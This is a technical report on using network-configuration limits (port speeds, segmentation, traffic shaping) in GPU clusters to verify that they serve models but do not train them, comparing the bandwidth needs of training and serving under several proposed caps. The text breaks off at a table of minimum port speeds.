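# Network-configuration limits on AI clusters: port speeds, segmentation and traffic shaping

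## What a configuration limit is, and the networks it applies to

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), networked so that they can work on one task. Clusters are used for both training and serving models. Training adjusts a model's billions of numerical weights until its output is good, and serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Serving needs far fewer at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that around ten chips could hold one of the best models of the time, and that perhaps 128 would run it efficiently.

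That difference suggests a way to restrict a cluster to serving. The operator divides the chips into pods, which are groups of chips with fast links to each other and a restricted link to everything else. Each pod can still answer requests, but the pods can no longer work together well enough to train a large model in a reasonable time. The cheapest way to restrict the links is to change settings in the switches and network cards already in the data centre. A restriction made this way is called a configuration limit.

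Convincing another party that such limits are in place is hard. The prover is the party that operates the cluster and claims to comply. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a foreign government, checks the claim, and an auditor or inspector acts for the verifier.

### The networks inside a cluster

A modern cluster contains several networks that run at very different speeds. NVIDIA (2025) lists five in its reference architecture for GB200 racks: NVLink, a compute fabric, a storage fabric and two management networks.

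NVLink is NVIDIA's scale-up network, the very fast set of links among chips in one server or rack. A table in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU in a 72-GPU Blackwell Ultra rack, and 3.6 TB/s for each GPU in the newer Vera Rubin rack. AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor, has an equivalent. Nokia's *AI Cluster with Backend, Frontend, and Storage Networks* (2025), a design guide for data-centre engineers, describes a server in which eight AMD GPUs all reach one another over an internal fabric. This data never passes through an external switch, so the switch's settings can't slow it down. The smallest pod that ordinary network settings can create is therefore one server or, with the newest designs, one rack.

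The back-end network, also called the scale-out network or, by NVIDIA, the "compute fabric", joins chips across servers and racks. Each server connects to it through network cards, or NICs, and high-end training servers usually have as many back-end ports as GPUs. Cables run from the NICs to switches, which forward data between ports. The switches nearest the servers are leaf switches, and a second layer, the spine switches, joins the leaves. In one of Nokia's examples, eight leaf switches with 32 ports each give half their ports to GPUs and half to the spine, which makes a block of 128 GPUs. With bigger switches, a block holds 512 GPUs, and a full set of spine switches joins 4,096 GPUs. Nokia calls this larger network a pod, but unlike a pod in this report, its links to the outside are not restricted.

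Back-end speeds have risen quickly. The NIC in the Blackwell Ultra rack runs at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and NVIDIA gives each Rubin GPU 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) of NIC bandwidth. Engineers quote NIC speeds in bits and the speeds of links between chips in bytes, which are eight bits each. NVLink figures also add both directions together. Measured in the same units and in one direction, a GPU has about nine times as much bandwidth inside its rack as out of it in both generations. Operators can build the back-end network from Ethernet, the standard for ordinary office and data-centre networks, or from InfiniBand, a rival standard with roots in supercomputing. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists 800 Gb/s versions of both for the company's eight-GPU Rubin system.

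Users reach the machines through the front-end network. Juniper's *AI Use Case and Reference Design* describes it as the gateway for starting training or inference jobs and monitoring their progress, and in Nokia's design it also connects to the internet. When a cluster serves models, this network carries the requests and responses. Some servers connect to it through a DPU, which is a NIC with its own processor and operating system. Each compute tray in NVIDIA's Rubin racks has 800 Gb/s of DPU bandwidth.

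The storage network connects servers to the machines that store datasets and finished models. In Nokia's design, GPUs have no direct port on it. A server usually has only one or two NICs for storage, though these can be fast, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* specifies 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. Administrators use two management networks. The in-band network runs through the servers' ordinary operating systems and carries software installation and monitoring traffic, while the out-of-band network reaches the small controllers that can restart a device when its main system is down. The switch that NVIDIA specifies for out-of-band management has 48 ports of 1 Gb/s each and four of 100 Gb/s.

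These networks have different roles but don't always use different equipment. Cisco sells one family of switches for the front-end, storage, back-end and out-of-band networks. NVIDIA's GB200 design puts storage and in-band management on a shared Ethernet fabric and divides that fabric by segmentation, so the boundary between two networks can be a configuration setting.

For a limit on pods, this means that the uplink, the connection or set of connections through which a pod reaches anything outside itself, includes much more than the back-end ports. Two pods that can write to the same storage system can exchange data through files. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a detour in which chips pass data to the server's main processor, which forwards it to other chips with some loss of speed. Even the 1 Gb/s management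 port could carry a thousand times the 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) that Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, for everything leaving a pod.

### What training sends and what serving sends

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and work backwards to compute the gradients, which are numbers used to decide which way and how far to change each weight. The model reads and predicts text as tokens, which are word fragments. One pod can do all of this alone, but slowly. To go faster, the developer has to divide the work among many pods, and how the work is divided determines what crosses the uplinks.

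In data parallelism, every pod holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. To keep the copies identical, each pod sends out its gradients and receives the average across all pods before the next step. There is one gradient per weight, so a pod training a model with 405 billion weights sends 405 billion numbers and receives as many every few seconds.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model into consecutive groups of layers and gives each pod one group. Each pod computes its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the next pod. Gradients for those activations then travel back the other way. This involves much less data than exchanging gradients for all the weights, but the activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, and the pods have to send such a list for every token in the batch.

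Serving requires neither exchange, because each copy of the model handles its own requests independently. Text enters and leaves the pod as tokens, each represented by a single number, its position in the vocabulary. The chips in a pod still exchange heavy traffic as they share the model's work, but that traffic stays on the pod's fast internal links.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) measured the contrast on two servers with two GPUs each and found that training traffic between the servers was about 100,000 times that of serving. As the paper acknowledges, four GPUs and small models are a weak guide to the exact ratio in a production cluster. The direction of the result is more certain, because it follows from what each workload has to send. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), a study of data centres in orbit,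 similarly finds that serving a model with a trillion weights involves a few racks for seconds to minutes and is limited by memory speed before network speed.

Serving a model can also require large transfers. A pod has to load the model first, though this happens only occasionally and in one direction. A harder case is that some operators read the prompt on one group of machines and write the answer on another. The second group then needs the first group's KV cache, the stored intermediate results for every token of the prompt. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) models this for serving split between sites and finds that, for a model with 70 billion weights, a 100 Gb/s link fills up at little more than one request per second. A more compact cache and a 400 Gb/s link raise that to about 37 requests per second. Under a tight limit, an operator would have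 to keep both stages within one pod.

Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo let pods train separately for many steps between synchronisations. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, is a different problem because much of it consists of running the model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates practice attempts on the 95% of its chips that a verifier watches and computes the weight updates on a hidden 5%. The developer would still have to send each updated model back to the watched chips, which a low cap would slow. The contrast between gradients and tokens therefore holds cleanly only for pre-training, the long first phase in which a developer updates all the weights of a model on a mass of text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin restrict their claim in much the same way.

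### The exact definition, and three test cases

A configuration limit is a restriction that exists only as a stored setting, on equipment that would carry more traffic under a different setting. The setting might be a port speed, or a rate limit enforced by shaping, which delays excess traffic, or policing, which drops it. It might also be a VLAN, a label that makes one physical switch behave as several separate networks, or an access list, the ordered rules by which a device permits or blocks traffic.

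The word "only" in the definition distinguishes configuration limits from three other ways to restrict the same traffic. The first is a limit fixed in the chip, which depends on how the manufacturer built the chip or on protections inside it, and which an operator cannot lift through normal administration. The second is special limiting hardware, which restricts traffic by its construction. Scher and Thiergart describe a hypothetical device with a physical switch that allows a pod either about 1 Mb/s or a normal 400 Gb/s, with the setting visible to an inspector or a security camera. The third is removing cables, which eliminates the path altogether.

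If an operator sets a 400 Gb/s switch port to run at 100 Gb/s, the limit is purely one of configuration. The port, the cable and the card at the other end could all carry four times as much, and a short command would make them do so. If the operator also replaces the transceiver, the plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light, with one that supports only 100 Gb/s, then hardware limits the speed too. Someone would have to go to the rack and swap the module to raise it.

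Disabling a port in software while its cable stays in place is a configuration limit. Unplugging the cable stops traffic just as completely, but it is not a configuration limit because no setting can send data through an unplugged cable. Scher and Thiergart think that plugging and unplugging cables would work as a limit, though perhaps not as a lasting solution.

A speed cap set by a network card's signed firmware is not a configuration limit, provided that the card's signature check holds and the manufacturer refuses to sign faster firmware. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device, and a card that checks signatures loads only firmware cryptographically signed by its manufacturer. As with a configuration limit, the cap is a stored value and the card's circuits could run faster, but the operator cannot change the value because they cannot sign new firmware. If the manufacturer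 has already published signed firmware without the cap, and the card will accept it, the operator can install that version, so the cap is a configuration limit.

"Setting" therefore has to mean a value that whoever administers the device can change. The literature mostly draws the line in the same place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) classes bandwidth caps enforced by firmware as chip-level controls, alongside hard-coded ones, and treats the separation of pods by data-centre infrastructure as the other route. A restriction can be delivered as software and still be outside the operator's control. For example, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a firmware update that would disable AI chips without an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Existing chips could support this within about a year if they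 have certain security features.

The same reasoning applies to DPUs, which the engineering firm Amodo used in 2026 to prototype bandwidth limits on individual server trays. The cap is a configuration limit if the prover has root access to the DPU, meaning full administrative control, and something stronger if someone else has that access instead.

### From the fixed set to the network switch

The idea began as a proposal about chips. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described a "fixed set", a group of chips with fast connections to one another and severely limited communication with anything else. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, explain how this might work. The manufacturer would assemble the chips into a pod and authorise each to connect only with the others in it. A hardware root of trust, a protected component that the system's security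 checks rely on, would verify the connections, and the chips would disable themselves if they detected altered firmware or an extra chip. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an "adjustable cap", under which each chip would have a cryptographic identity and could communicate with only a permitted number of others until a regulator authorised more.

Both versions need chips that do not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that NVLink already gives NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, fast connections within a pod, but that nobody has built the enforced restriction on connections outside it. Practical problems also remain, such as replacing a broken chip in a pod that is supposed to reject new chips.

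Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction from the chip to the networking equipment around it. Their method therefore can't rely on the chips' built-in defences, and inspectors have to enter the data centre. But it works on chips already in use, and they judged it highly feasible in under two years. The parties can also change pod sizes and speeds as AI methods change. Scher and Thiergart count this flexibility as a weakness too, because a government that decided to leave the agreement could quickly restore the fast network.

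Their preferred version still uses special equipment with a visible switch position. A configuration limit uses only the devices already in the racks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software-only prototype is close to this. It mostly measures traffic and raises alerts, though they also propose a hard cap. They think an engineering team could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks with no capital spending. They also concede that the prover could trivially falsify the results, because the prover's own machines do the measuring and reporting.

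Operators already use similar limits to protect themselves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes controls on outgoing bandwidth among its defences against the theft of model weights. The same technique can be applied to a prover, but the prover itself may want to get round the limit, whereas a company guarding its own weights wants it to hold.

### The claim the limit is meant to support

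In its simplest form, the claim is that the chips in a given facility took no part in a large training run over a given period. To support this claim, Scher and Thiergart aim for limits that would make large training slow rather than impossible, taking something like 100 times as long as on the same chips with a fast network. They consider this a strong deterrent. The verifier can check the claim without seeing the model, the data or the code, which is an attraction for the prover.

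The limit gives little information about what happens inside a pod, where a prover could still train a small model. It also cannot show which of two models a pod is serving. If the pods are very small, however, the limit can support a claim about the size of the models being served. Llama 3.1 405B, at the usual 16-bit precision, does not fit on a server with eight H100 GPUs, so a prover with slow links between pods of four chips could argue that it is not serving models of that size efficiently.

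How much proof the claim needs depends on how far the verifier can trust the prover. Sarbakysh and Moskvin have the verifier propose the threshold and supply the monitoring software, while the prover installs it and attests that the figures are complete and true. They accept weak security in this first version so that it is easy to adopt for building confidence within one country. Scher and Thiergart assume a state with ample resources that is trying to cheat. The verifier then needs good reason to believe that every relevant chip is in a pod, that the limits cover every uplink, and that they stayed in force for the whole period. An inspector can count chips and trace cables, but the verifier at first has to rely on the prover's own devices to report the settings.

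## How low the cap must be to stop training but allow serving

A cap on a pod's uplink must be at least the rate at which the pod moves text when serving users at full speed, because a lower cap costs a compliant operator money. It must also be well below the rate at which pods can usefully train together, because a cap close to that rate would not deter anyone from training across pods. The gap between the two rates has shrunk since Scher and Thiergart first estimated them in 2024.

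### The 2024 estimate

Scher and Thiergart based their analysis on Llama 3.1 405B because its developer, Meta, had published detailed figures on how it trained and ran the model. They assumed pods of 128 H100 chips because Meta mostly used groups of that size to hold one copy of the model during training.

Meta's cluster took about 6.2 seconds to process each batch of roughly 16 million tokens. Under ordinary data parallelism, a pod exchanges 405 billion gradients after each batch, which at 16 bits each come to about 812 GB in each direction. Moving that much every 6.2 seconds takes 131 GB/s.

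Serving needs far less bandwidth than training. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could process about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would take in about 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s). The pod generates answers more slowly, so it needs to send out only about 17 KB/s. As a check, Scher and Thiergart also calculated that text enters a pod at 45 KB/s during training.

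On these figures training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving. But a violator facing a cap would not train in the ordinary way. It would use a low-communication method such as DiLoCo, in which each pod holds a complete copy of the model and works as follows:

1. Every pod starts from the same weights and trains alone, on its own text, for a set number of steps.
2. Each pod subtracts its new weights from the starting ones. The result, called a pseudo-gradient, summarises everything the pod learned in those steps.
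3. The pods average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update the shared starting weights.
4. Every pod takes the updated weights and begins again.

The pods can also compress what they send, for example by sending only the largest values and rounding them heavily. The average rate each pod needs, in each direction, is then

size of the weights ÷ (compression × steps between exchanges × seconds per step).

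Scher and Thiergart assumed 100-fold compression and 100 steps between exchanges. Their evidence was thin but reasonable. DiLoCo had matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges on a model of 150 million weights, and a follow-up on 1.1 billion weights did nearly as well with 125 steps but worse with 500. A separate method had compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, without harming the result. Multiplying the two assumed savings gives a 10,000-fold reduction, though they admit that the savings may not combine so neatly. For Llama, the result is 812 GB ÷ (100 × 100 × 6.2 s), or about 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s).

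The cap therefore had to lie between 85 KB/s and 13.1 MB/s, and they proposed 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction. That is about 1.5 times what serving needs. Under this cap, the low-communication run would need 18 hours for an exchange that should take about ten minutes, so training would take roughly 100 times as long.

They also checked pipeline parallelism, supposing that an operator claiming to serve users from 128 pods was secretly training one very deep model across all of them. Even with an unusually narrow model, which keeps the activations small, 125 KB/s carries only 12.5 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression, the rate rises to 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

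Scher and Thiergart call the cap illustrative and say that a real one would need input from AI developers on how their clusters work. Their weakest estimate is probably the serving speed, which they scaled up from a 16-GPU test because little public data existed on larger serving clusters.

The hundredfold slowdown matters because a milder restriction can slow training very little. If chips spend 10% of each training step exchanging data, doubling the time for those exchanges lengthens the step by only 10%. In 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of powerful chips with very fast links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 whose NVLink bandwidth was 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then trained its V3 model, one of the strongest openly available models of its time, on about 2,000 H800s. The H800's limit was built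 into the chip rather than set by configuration, and it applied to links within a server, but the same arithmetic applies to an uplink.

### Low-communication training in 2026

The 10,000-fold saving was a guess in 2024, and a single training run has since achieved about 4,400-fold. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 72 billion weights with up to 20 participants at a time, connected by the ordinary internet. Each participant had at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The saving came from exchanging updates only every 30 steps and compressing them more than 146-fold.

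Lidin and colleagues measured the exchanges assuming that no participant downloaded faster than 500 Mb/s or uploaded faster than 110 Mb/s. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in one data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues say the comparisons are not fully controlled. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the run is far from the frontier. The upload speed is almost the same as the 105 Mb/s (13.1 MB/s) that Scher and Thiergart had assumed, although the run used a smaller model and smaller pods.

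Exchanging updates less often saves more bandwidth but makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested links of 100 and 200 Mb/s. With eight groups of chips at 100 Mb/s, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 raised the share of time the chips were busy from 36% to 85%. It also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.65 to 28.17. A violator therefore can't get around a cap just by synchronising less often, at least with the methods tested so far.

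Developers also have reasons other than evasion to adopt these methods. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google trains with groups of chips that don't wait for one another, so one broken chip doesn't halt the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism, with comparable results on models of up to 9 billion weights. If large companies adopt such methods for reliability, the methods will keep improving even if no one is trying to get around a cap.

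Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training spread over many small sites joined by 100 Mb/s connections. Reaching 10^25 operations, a scale at which EU rules impose extra duties on developers, cost about three times as much this way as training in one place. Rahman concludes that the extra cost would be no great barrier to a determined violator. The model extrapolates from much smaller experiments, though Rahman says the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic about the violator's chances.

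A cap at ordinary internet speeds would therefore do little. The limits that Scher and Thiergart consider are about 100 times lower, and at those rates the published methods still have serious problems. With limits this low, a single overlooked connection matters a great deal, because a 500 Mb/s link, which they compare to a 5G phone, carries more than four times what their low-communication run needs.

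### What the July 2026 experiment measured

Sarbakysh and Moskvin provide measurements to compare with these estimates. They used two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Scher supervised the project, so it is not an independent check on the 2024 proposal.

For the forbidden workload, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller model across both servers, and traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. For the permitted workload, they served text from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which produced around 10 KB/s of traffic. They also tested image and video generation, because Scher and Thiergart had worried that these might not fit under a cap. An image generator answering one request every two seconds peaked at about 700 KB/s. Short video clips needed less, since each clip took so long to compute that the bursts were far apart.

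They then trained the same 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which were easy to distinguish from serving traffic. They recommend an alert for sustained bursts above 1 MB/s and say that a hard limit at that rate would stop the prohibited runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

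The comparison between ordinary training and text serving is convincing. The DiLoCo result is weaker because the bursts come from the simplest version of the method. A later variant, Streaming DiLoCo, removes most of the peak by sending the update in pieces over many steps. Compression matters even more. At 1 MB/s, sending the 100 GB would take over a day, but compression like that of Lidin and colleagues would reduce it to around a gigabyte, which would take less than half an hour. For a model this small, a hard limit of 1 MB/s might slow a well-designed run very little. Larger models have proportionally larger updates, so the cap slows them more.

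The image result also comes from very little hardware. A rack of modern GPUs would generate many images at once, so an image service's traffic could easily exceed 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect the parties to adjust the limit to the type and volume of requests. They acknowledge that they did not test common serving optimisations.

### Serving now needs more than the 2024 cap allows

An estimate in the same study poses a problem for the original proposal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin considered a node of 72 current GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Published benchmarks show speeds of up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, the node needs about 1.4 MB/s.

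That is about 17 times the 2024 serving estimate, though the pod has little more than half as many GPUs. Under the 125 KB/s cap, the node could run at less than a tenth of its capacity. Even the study's proposed limit of 1 MB/s is slightly too low for it to run at full capacity.

The bandwidth needed for training has hardly changed. With a step every ten seconds, ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs about 134 GB/s in each direction. Dividing by 10,000, as Scher and Thiergart did, gives 13.4 MB/s for low-communication training, which is only about ten times what serving needs. On these numbers, a cap set just high enough for serving would make the prohibited run take ten times as long, compared with 100 times in the 2024 proposal.

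Two changes could recover some of the difference. Scher and Thiergart think text could be compressed to less than one bit per token, which would bring the 72-GPU node back to about 90 KB/s. They also suggest separate caps on incoming and outgoing traffic, because a serving pod receives much more than it sends, while a training pod must send its updates as well as receive the average. In their Llama example, an outgoing cap near the 17 KB/s that serving requires would slow the low-communication run more than 700-fold.

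Another difficulty is serving that spreads one model over several racks. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) describes reading prompts and writing answers on separate machines as the standard approach for serving at large scale. One copy of MiniMax-M2.5, reading prompts of 32,000 tokens, produces KV cache for the answering machines at about 60 Gb/s. *PDD* (2026), a proposal for splitting the two stages between data centres, puts the requirement for its own workload above 180 Gb/s. Storing earlier parts of each conversation on the answering machines can cut this up to tenfold, to about 18 Gb/s. Even that is thousands of times more than the caps proposed by Scher and Thiergart or by Sarbakysh and Moskvin.

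A tight cap requires both stages to run inside one pod. This gets harder as manufacturers build chips specialised for one stage or the other, since each pod would need both kinds. The parties could allow bigger pods to make room, but a bigger pod can train a bigger model without using its uplink.

### Lucid Computing's higher cap

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design from Lucid Computing, which builds verification tools, allows each rack 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is 1,000 times the 2024 cap.

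The figure comes from an estimate of the most traffic an honest operator could need. The pod is a rack of 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 design, serving a model of 6 trillion weights, which is Lucid's guess at the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Such a rack could read at most about 450,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 MB/s at four bytes of text per token, which is close to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure. Lucid triples that rate to allow for encryption, formatting and repeated transmissions, which gives 5 to 6 MB/s. Most of the remaining allowance is for images. A rack with a heavy load of images to interpret might take in 30 to 60 MB/s, and the cap is about twice that.

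The 13.1 MB/s training run fits well under this cap, so Lucid relies on two further restrictions and aims the design only at new models about ten times larger than the one the pods are built to serve.

One restriction is memory, because training a model takes several times more of it than serving does. The chips must also store gradients and the optimiser's records for each weight. For a model of 60 trillion weights, Lucid puts the memory needed for training at 480 to 960 TB, while a rack has 13.5 TB on its GPUs. One pod could hold less than a thirtieth of that. DiLoCo assumes that every pod holds a full copy of the model, so the violator would have to split the model across pods and send activations over the capped uplinks for every token.

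The other restriction is random routing. Pods accept traffic only from a load balancer that both parties have agreed on, which sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen pod. A pod that has finished its part of the model therefore can't send its activations directly to the pod that holds the next part, and if it sent them through the balancer, most would reach a pod that can't use them.

Lucid's calculation combines the two. In the case most favourable to the violator, each pod also uses its slower memory, 30.5 TB in total, so the model fits across 16 pods:

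- An unrestricted rack would train on about 12,000 tokens per second. Each token's data has to cross between pods 30 times, forwards and back, at about 32 KB a time, which adds up to roughly 12 GB/s. Against a cap of 125 MB/s, training is over 90 times slower.
- Only one pod in 16 holds any given part of the model, so random routing wastes 15 of every 16 deliveries. This multiplies the slowdown by 16, to about 1,500.
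- If the violator compresses the activations fourfold, the slowdown falls to about 370.

This is the basis for Lucid's headline figure of at least 350, though it puts central estimates at 1,000 or more. For scale, a violator with 10,000 racks (720,000 GPUs) would need about four years to finish a run that 440 unrestricted racks could complete in three months.

These numbers are uncertain. Lucid says that the design has not been implemented or tested against attackers, and that a research tool built on Anthropic's Claude produced the appendix of cost estimates. The arithmetic follows from the inputs, but no experiment supports those inputs for a model of 60 trillion weights, far larger than any in the published work on low-communication training.

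The result also depends on the set-up. A cap of 10 Gb/s would divide every slowdown multiple by ten. If the operator could choose which pods sat behind which load balancer, it could cancel the effect of random routing, and the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25. To prevent this, Lucid proposes that auditors assign pods to balancers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

The protection weakens as the target model shrinks below 60 trillion weights, and then disappears. By Lucid's accounting of memory, a full training copy of a model with about 1.7 trillion weights fits on one rack's GPUs. Below that size, each pod can hold the whole model, so DiLoCo works as intended and the cap is the only obstacle. At 1 Gb/s it is a small one, since Lidin and colleagues trained their model over slower links. Nobody has shown that the method works at a trillion weights, but a verifier would be unwise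 to assume that it fails.

Random routing would also burden honest operators. Successive messages in a conversation go to different pods, so each pod has to reread the whole conversation, which removes most of the savings from storing conversations. Lucid also requires that pods only answer requests. If a model needs to search the web or run code, software outside the pod has to do it and return the result as a new request. Lucid expects this to be manageable for simple text services but much more disruptive for research.

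### Loading the model

A tight cap makes loading a model slow. Scher and Thiergart note that loading Llama 3.1 405B at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days. The comparison below uses the 13.1 MB/s run to judge how much each of the three proposed caps slows training.

| Cap per pod, each way | Slowdown of the 13.1 MB/s run | Loading Llama 3.1 405B (812 GB) | Loading a 6 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s (Scher and Thiergart) | about 105 times | 75 days | about 18 months |
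| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | about 13 times | 9 days | 69 days |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | none from the cap alone | under 2 hours | about 13 hours |

The 6 TB column corresponds to Lucid's 6-trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. Even at 1 Gb/s, replacing a model this size would take every rack out of service for more than half a day, unless the operator staggered the work or kept the old model running while the new one downloaded.

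The two lower caps need an exception, and Scher and Thiergart suggest restoring full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, which their special switch would allow. Pods could also use this window to exchange training updates, but at Llama's pace they would run nearly 28,000 steps between synchronisations, and the published experiments found problems at 1,000. A window that opened every few minutes would be far more dangerous, so how often it opens matters more than the speed it allows.

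Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other options, such as limiting the total sent over a long period or allowing rare bursts. In the more careful version, the operator first puts the weights on a server that the verifier trusts, which checks that they belong to an approved model and then passes them to the pod. Because loading goes in only one direction, a simpler rule could open the incoming direction for loading and keep the outgoing cap. A pod could then receive a model quickly but still could not send its own updates out.

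### Training that a cap does not reach

All of these caps work best against pre-training a model too large for one pod. A smaller model can be trained inside one pod without the uplink. On Lucid's assumptions, a single GB200 rack trains at about 2.9 × 10^17 operations per second. In about 40 days it would reach 10^24 operations, the ceiling on pre-training in an international agreement that Scher and others proposed in 2025. In a little over four months it would match the 3.3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek reported for V3. Real runs may well be less efficient, but even at a third of the speed a rack would pass the ceiling within four months. No uplink cap affects training inside a pod, so a verifier concerned about runs of this size would have to shrink the pods or monitor what they compute. Developers also use a large share of their chips for experiments, and small pods can run many small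 experiments in parallel.

LoRA leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so only the small set has to travel between pods. If that set were a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each exchange would be about 8 GB without compression, the same as in the compressed run that Scher and Thiergart used to set their cap. LoRA normally adapts an existing model, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe its use for pre-training as an open question.

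Reinforcement learning is probably the most serious gap, because most of its computing goes into practice attempts, which produce a small stream of tokens, as serving users does. Some sceptics think bandwidth caps alone would hardly slow this kind of training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning and list it among the main weaknesses of the approach.

The disagreement depends partly on how much of a model's ability comes from pre-training and how much from later training. Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model, so a cap that blocked larger pre-training runs would limit the models developers could start from, but they could keep improving the ones they already had. A cap would also not slow models that were writing high-quality training text, and Scher and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that developers might come to spend most of their computing on this, with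 weight updates a small remainder.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that some researchers call the value of networking restrictions "increasingly questionable" because large training runs can now use 100 times less bandwidth. That saving alone is not enough to defeat a cap, because ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as serving it. After a hundredfold saving, training still needs about 1,000 times as much as serving. Compression can cut that to about 10 times, and new methods would have to close the remaining gap.

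## Capping the rate: port speeds, shapers and policers

An operator can configure a cap on a pod's data rate in two ways. It can run the pod's ports at a lower speed, or it can leave them fast and have a device delay or drop traffic above a set rate. Lowering port speeds is simpler and leaves no room for bursts. But ports on AI equipment are so fast, and a pod has so many of them, that even the lowest speed setting usually lets through far too much traffic.

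### How a port gets its speed

A fast port sends data over several parallel electrical paths called lanes, and its speed is the lane speed times the number of lanes. NVIDIA's *Troubleshoot Layer 1* lists an 800 Gb/s port as eight lanes of 100 Gb/s, and a 400 Gb/s port as either eight lanes of 50 Gb/s or four of 100 Gb/s. A 1 Gb/s link runs a single lane, built for 10 or 25 Gb/s, at a reduced clock rate. To slow a port down, the switch uses fewer lanes, runs each lane more slowly, or both.

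Operators can also split one port into two, four or eight smaller ones, each with its own share of the lanes, and connect them to different machines with a branching cable. According to NVIDIA's *Switch Port Attributes*, an 800 Gb/s port on the company's SN5600 Ethernet switch can become four ports of 200 Gb/s, or eight of 100 Gb/s if the operator disables the port next to it. Each smaller port has its own speed setting, so an inspector who counts only the sockets on the front of a switch may miss most of the ports.

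The two ends of a link have to run at the same speed. They usually agree on the speed by auto-negotiation, in which each end advertises the speeds it can use. On NVIDIA's switches, a port with no set speed advertises every speed it supports. If the operator sets a speed and leaves auto-negotiation on, the port advertises only that speed. With auto-negotiation off, the port runs at the set speed, and someone has to configure the other end to match. Some links don't allow auto-negotiation, including those that use 400 Gb/s plug-in modules on NVIDIA's SN4700 switch. Both ends must also use the same method of error correction, or the link won't come up.

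In version 5.13 and earlier of Cumulus Linux, the operating system on these switches, setting only a port's speed also turned off auto-negotiation. From version 5.14, auto-negotiation stays on.

InfiniBand switches have separate settings for port width and speed. In NVIDIA's manual, the width setting lists how many lanes a port may use (one, two or four), and the speed setting specifies a generation of the standard, from SDR (10 Gb/s over four lanes) to NDR (400 Gb/s over four lanes). A port limited to one lane at SDR would therefore carry 2.5 Gb/s. Deleting the speed setting returns the port to its maximum speed.

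On NVIDIA's 800 Gb/s InfiniBand switches, the protocol adjusts the speed automatically, and the slowest generation NVIDIA lists is QDR, at 40 Gb/s over four lanes. The two ends of a link must still match. On one model, according to NVIDIA, a link to 400 Gb/s equipment stays down until someone changes the port's connection mode.

### The lowest speeds are still too high

The table gives the lowest Ethernet speeds on some current equipment. The last column shows how much a rack with 72 ports, one per GPU, could send if every port ran at that speed.

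| Equipment | Fastest port | Lowest speed on main ports | 72 ports at the lowest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SN4700 switch | 400 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s | 72 Gb/s |
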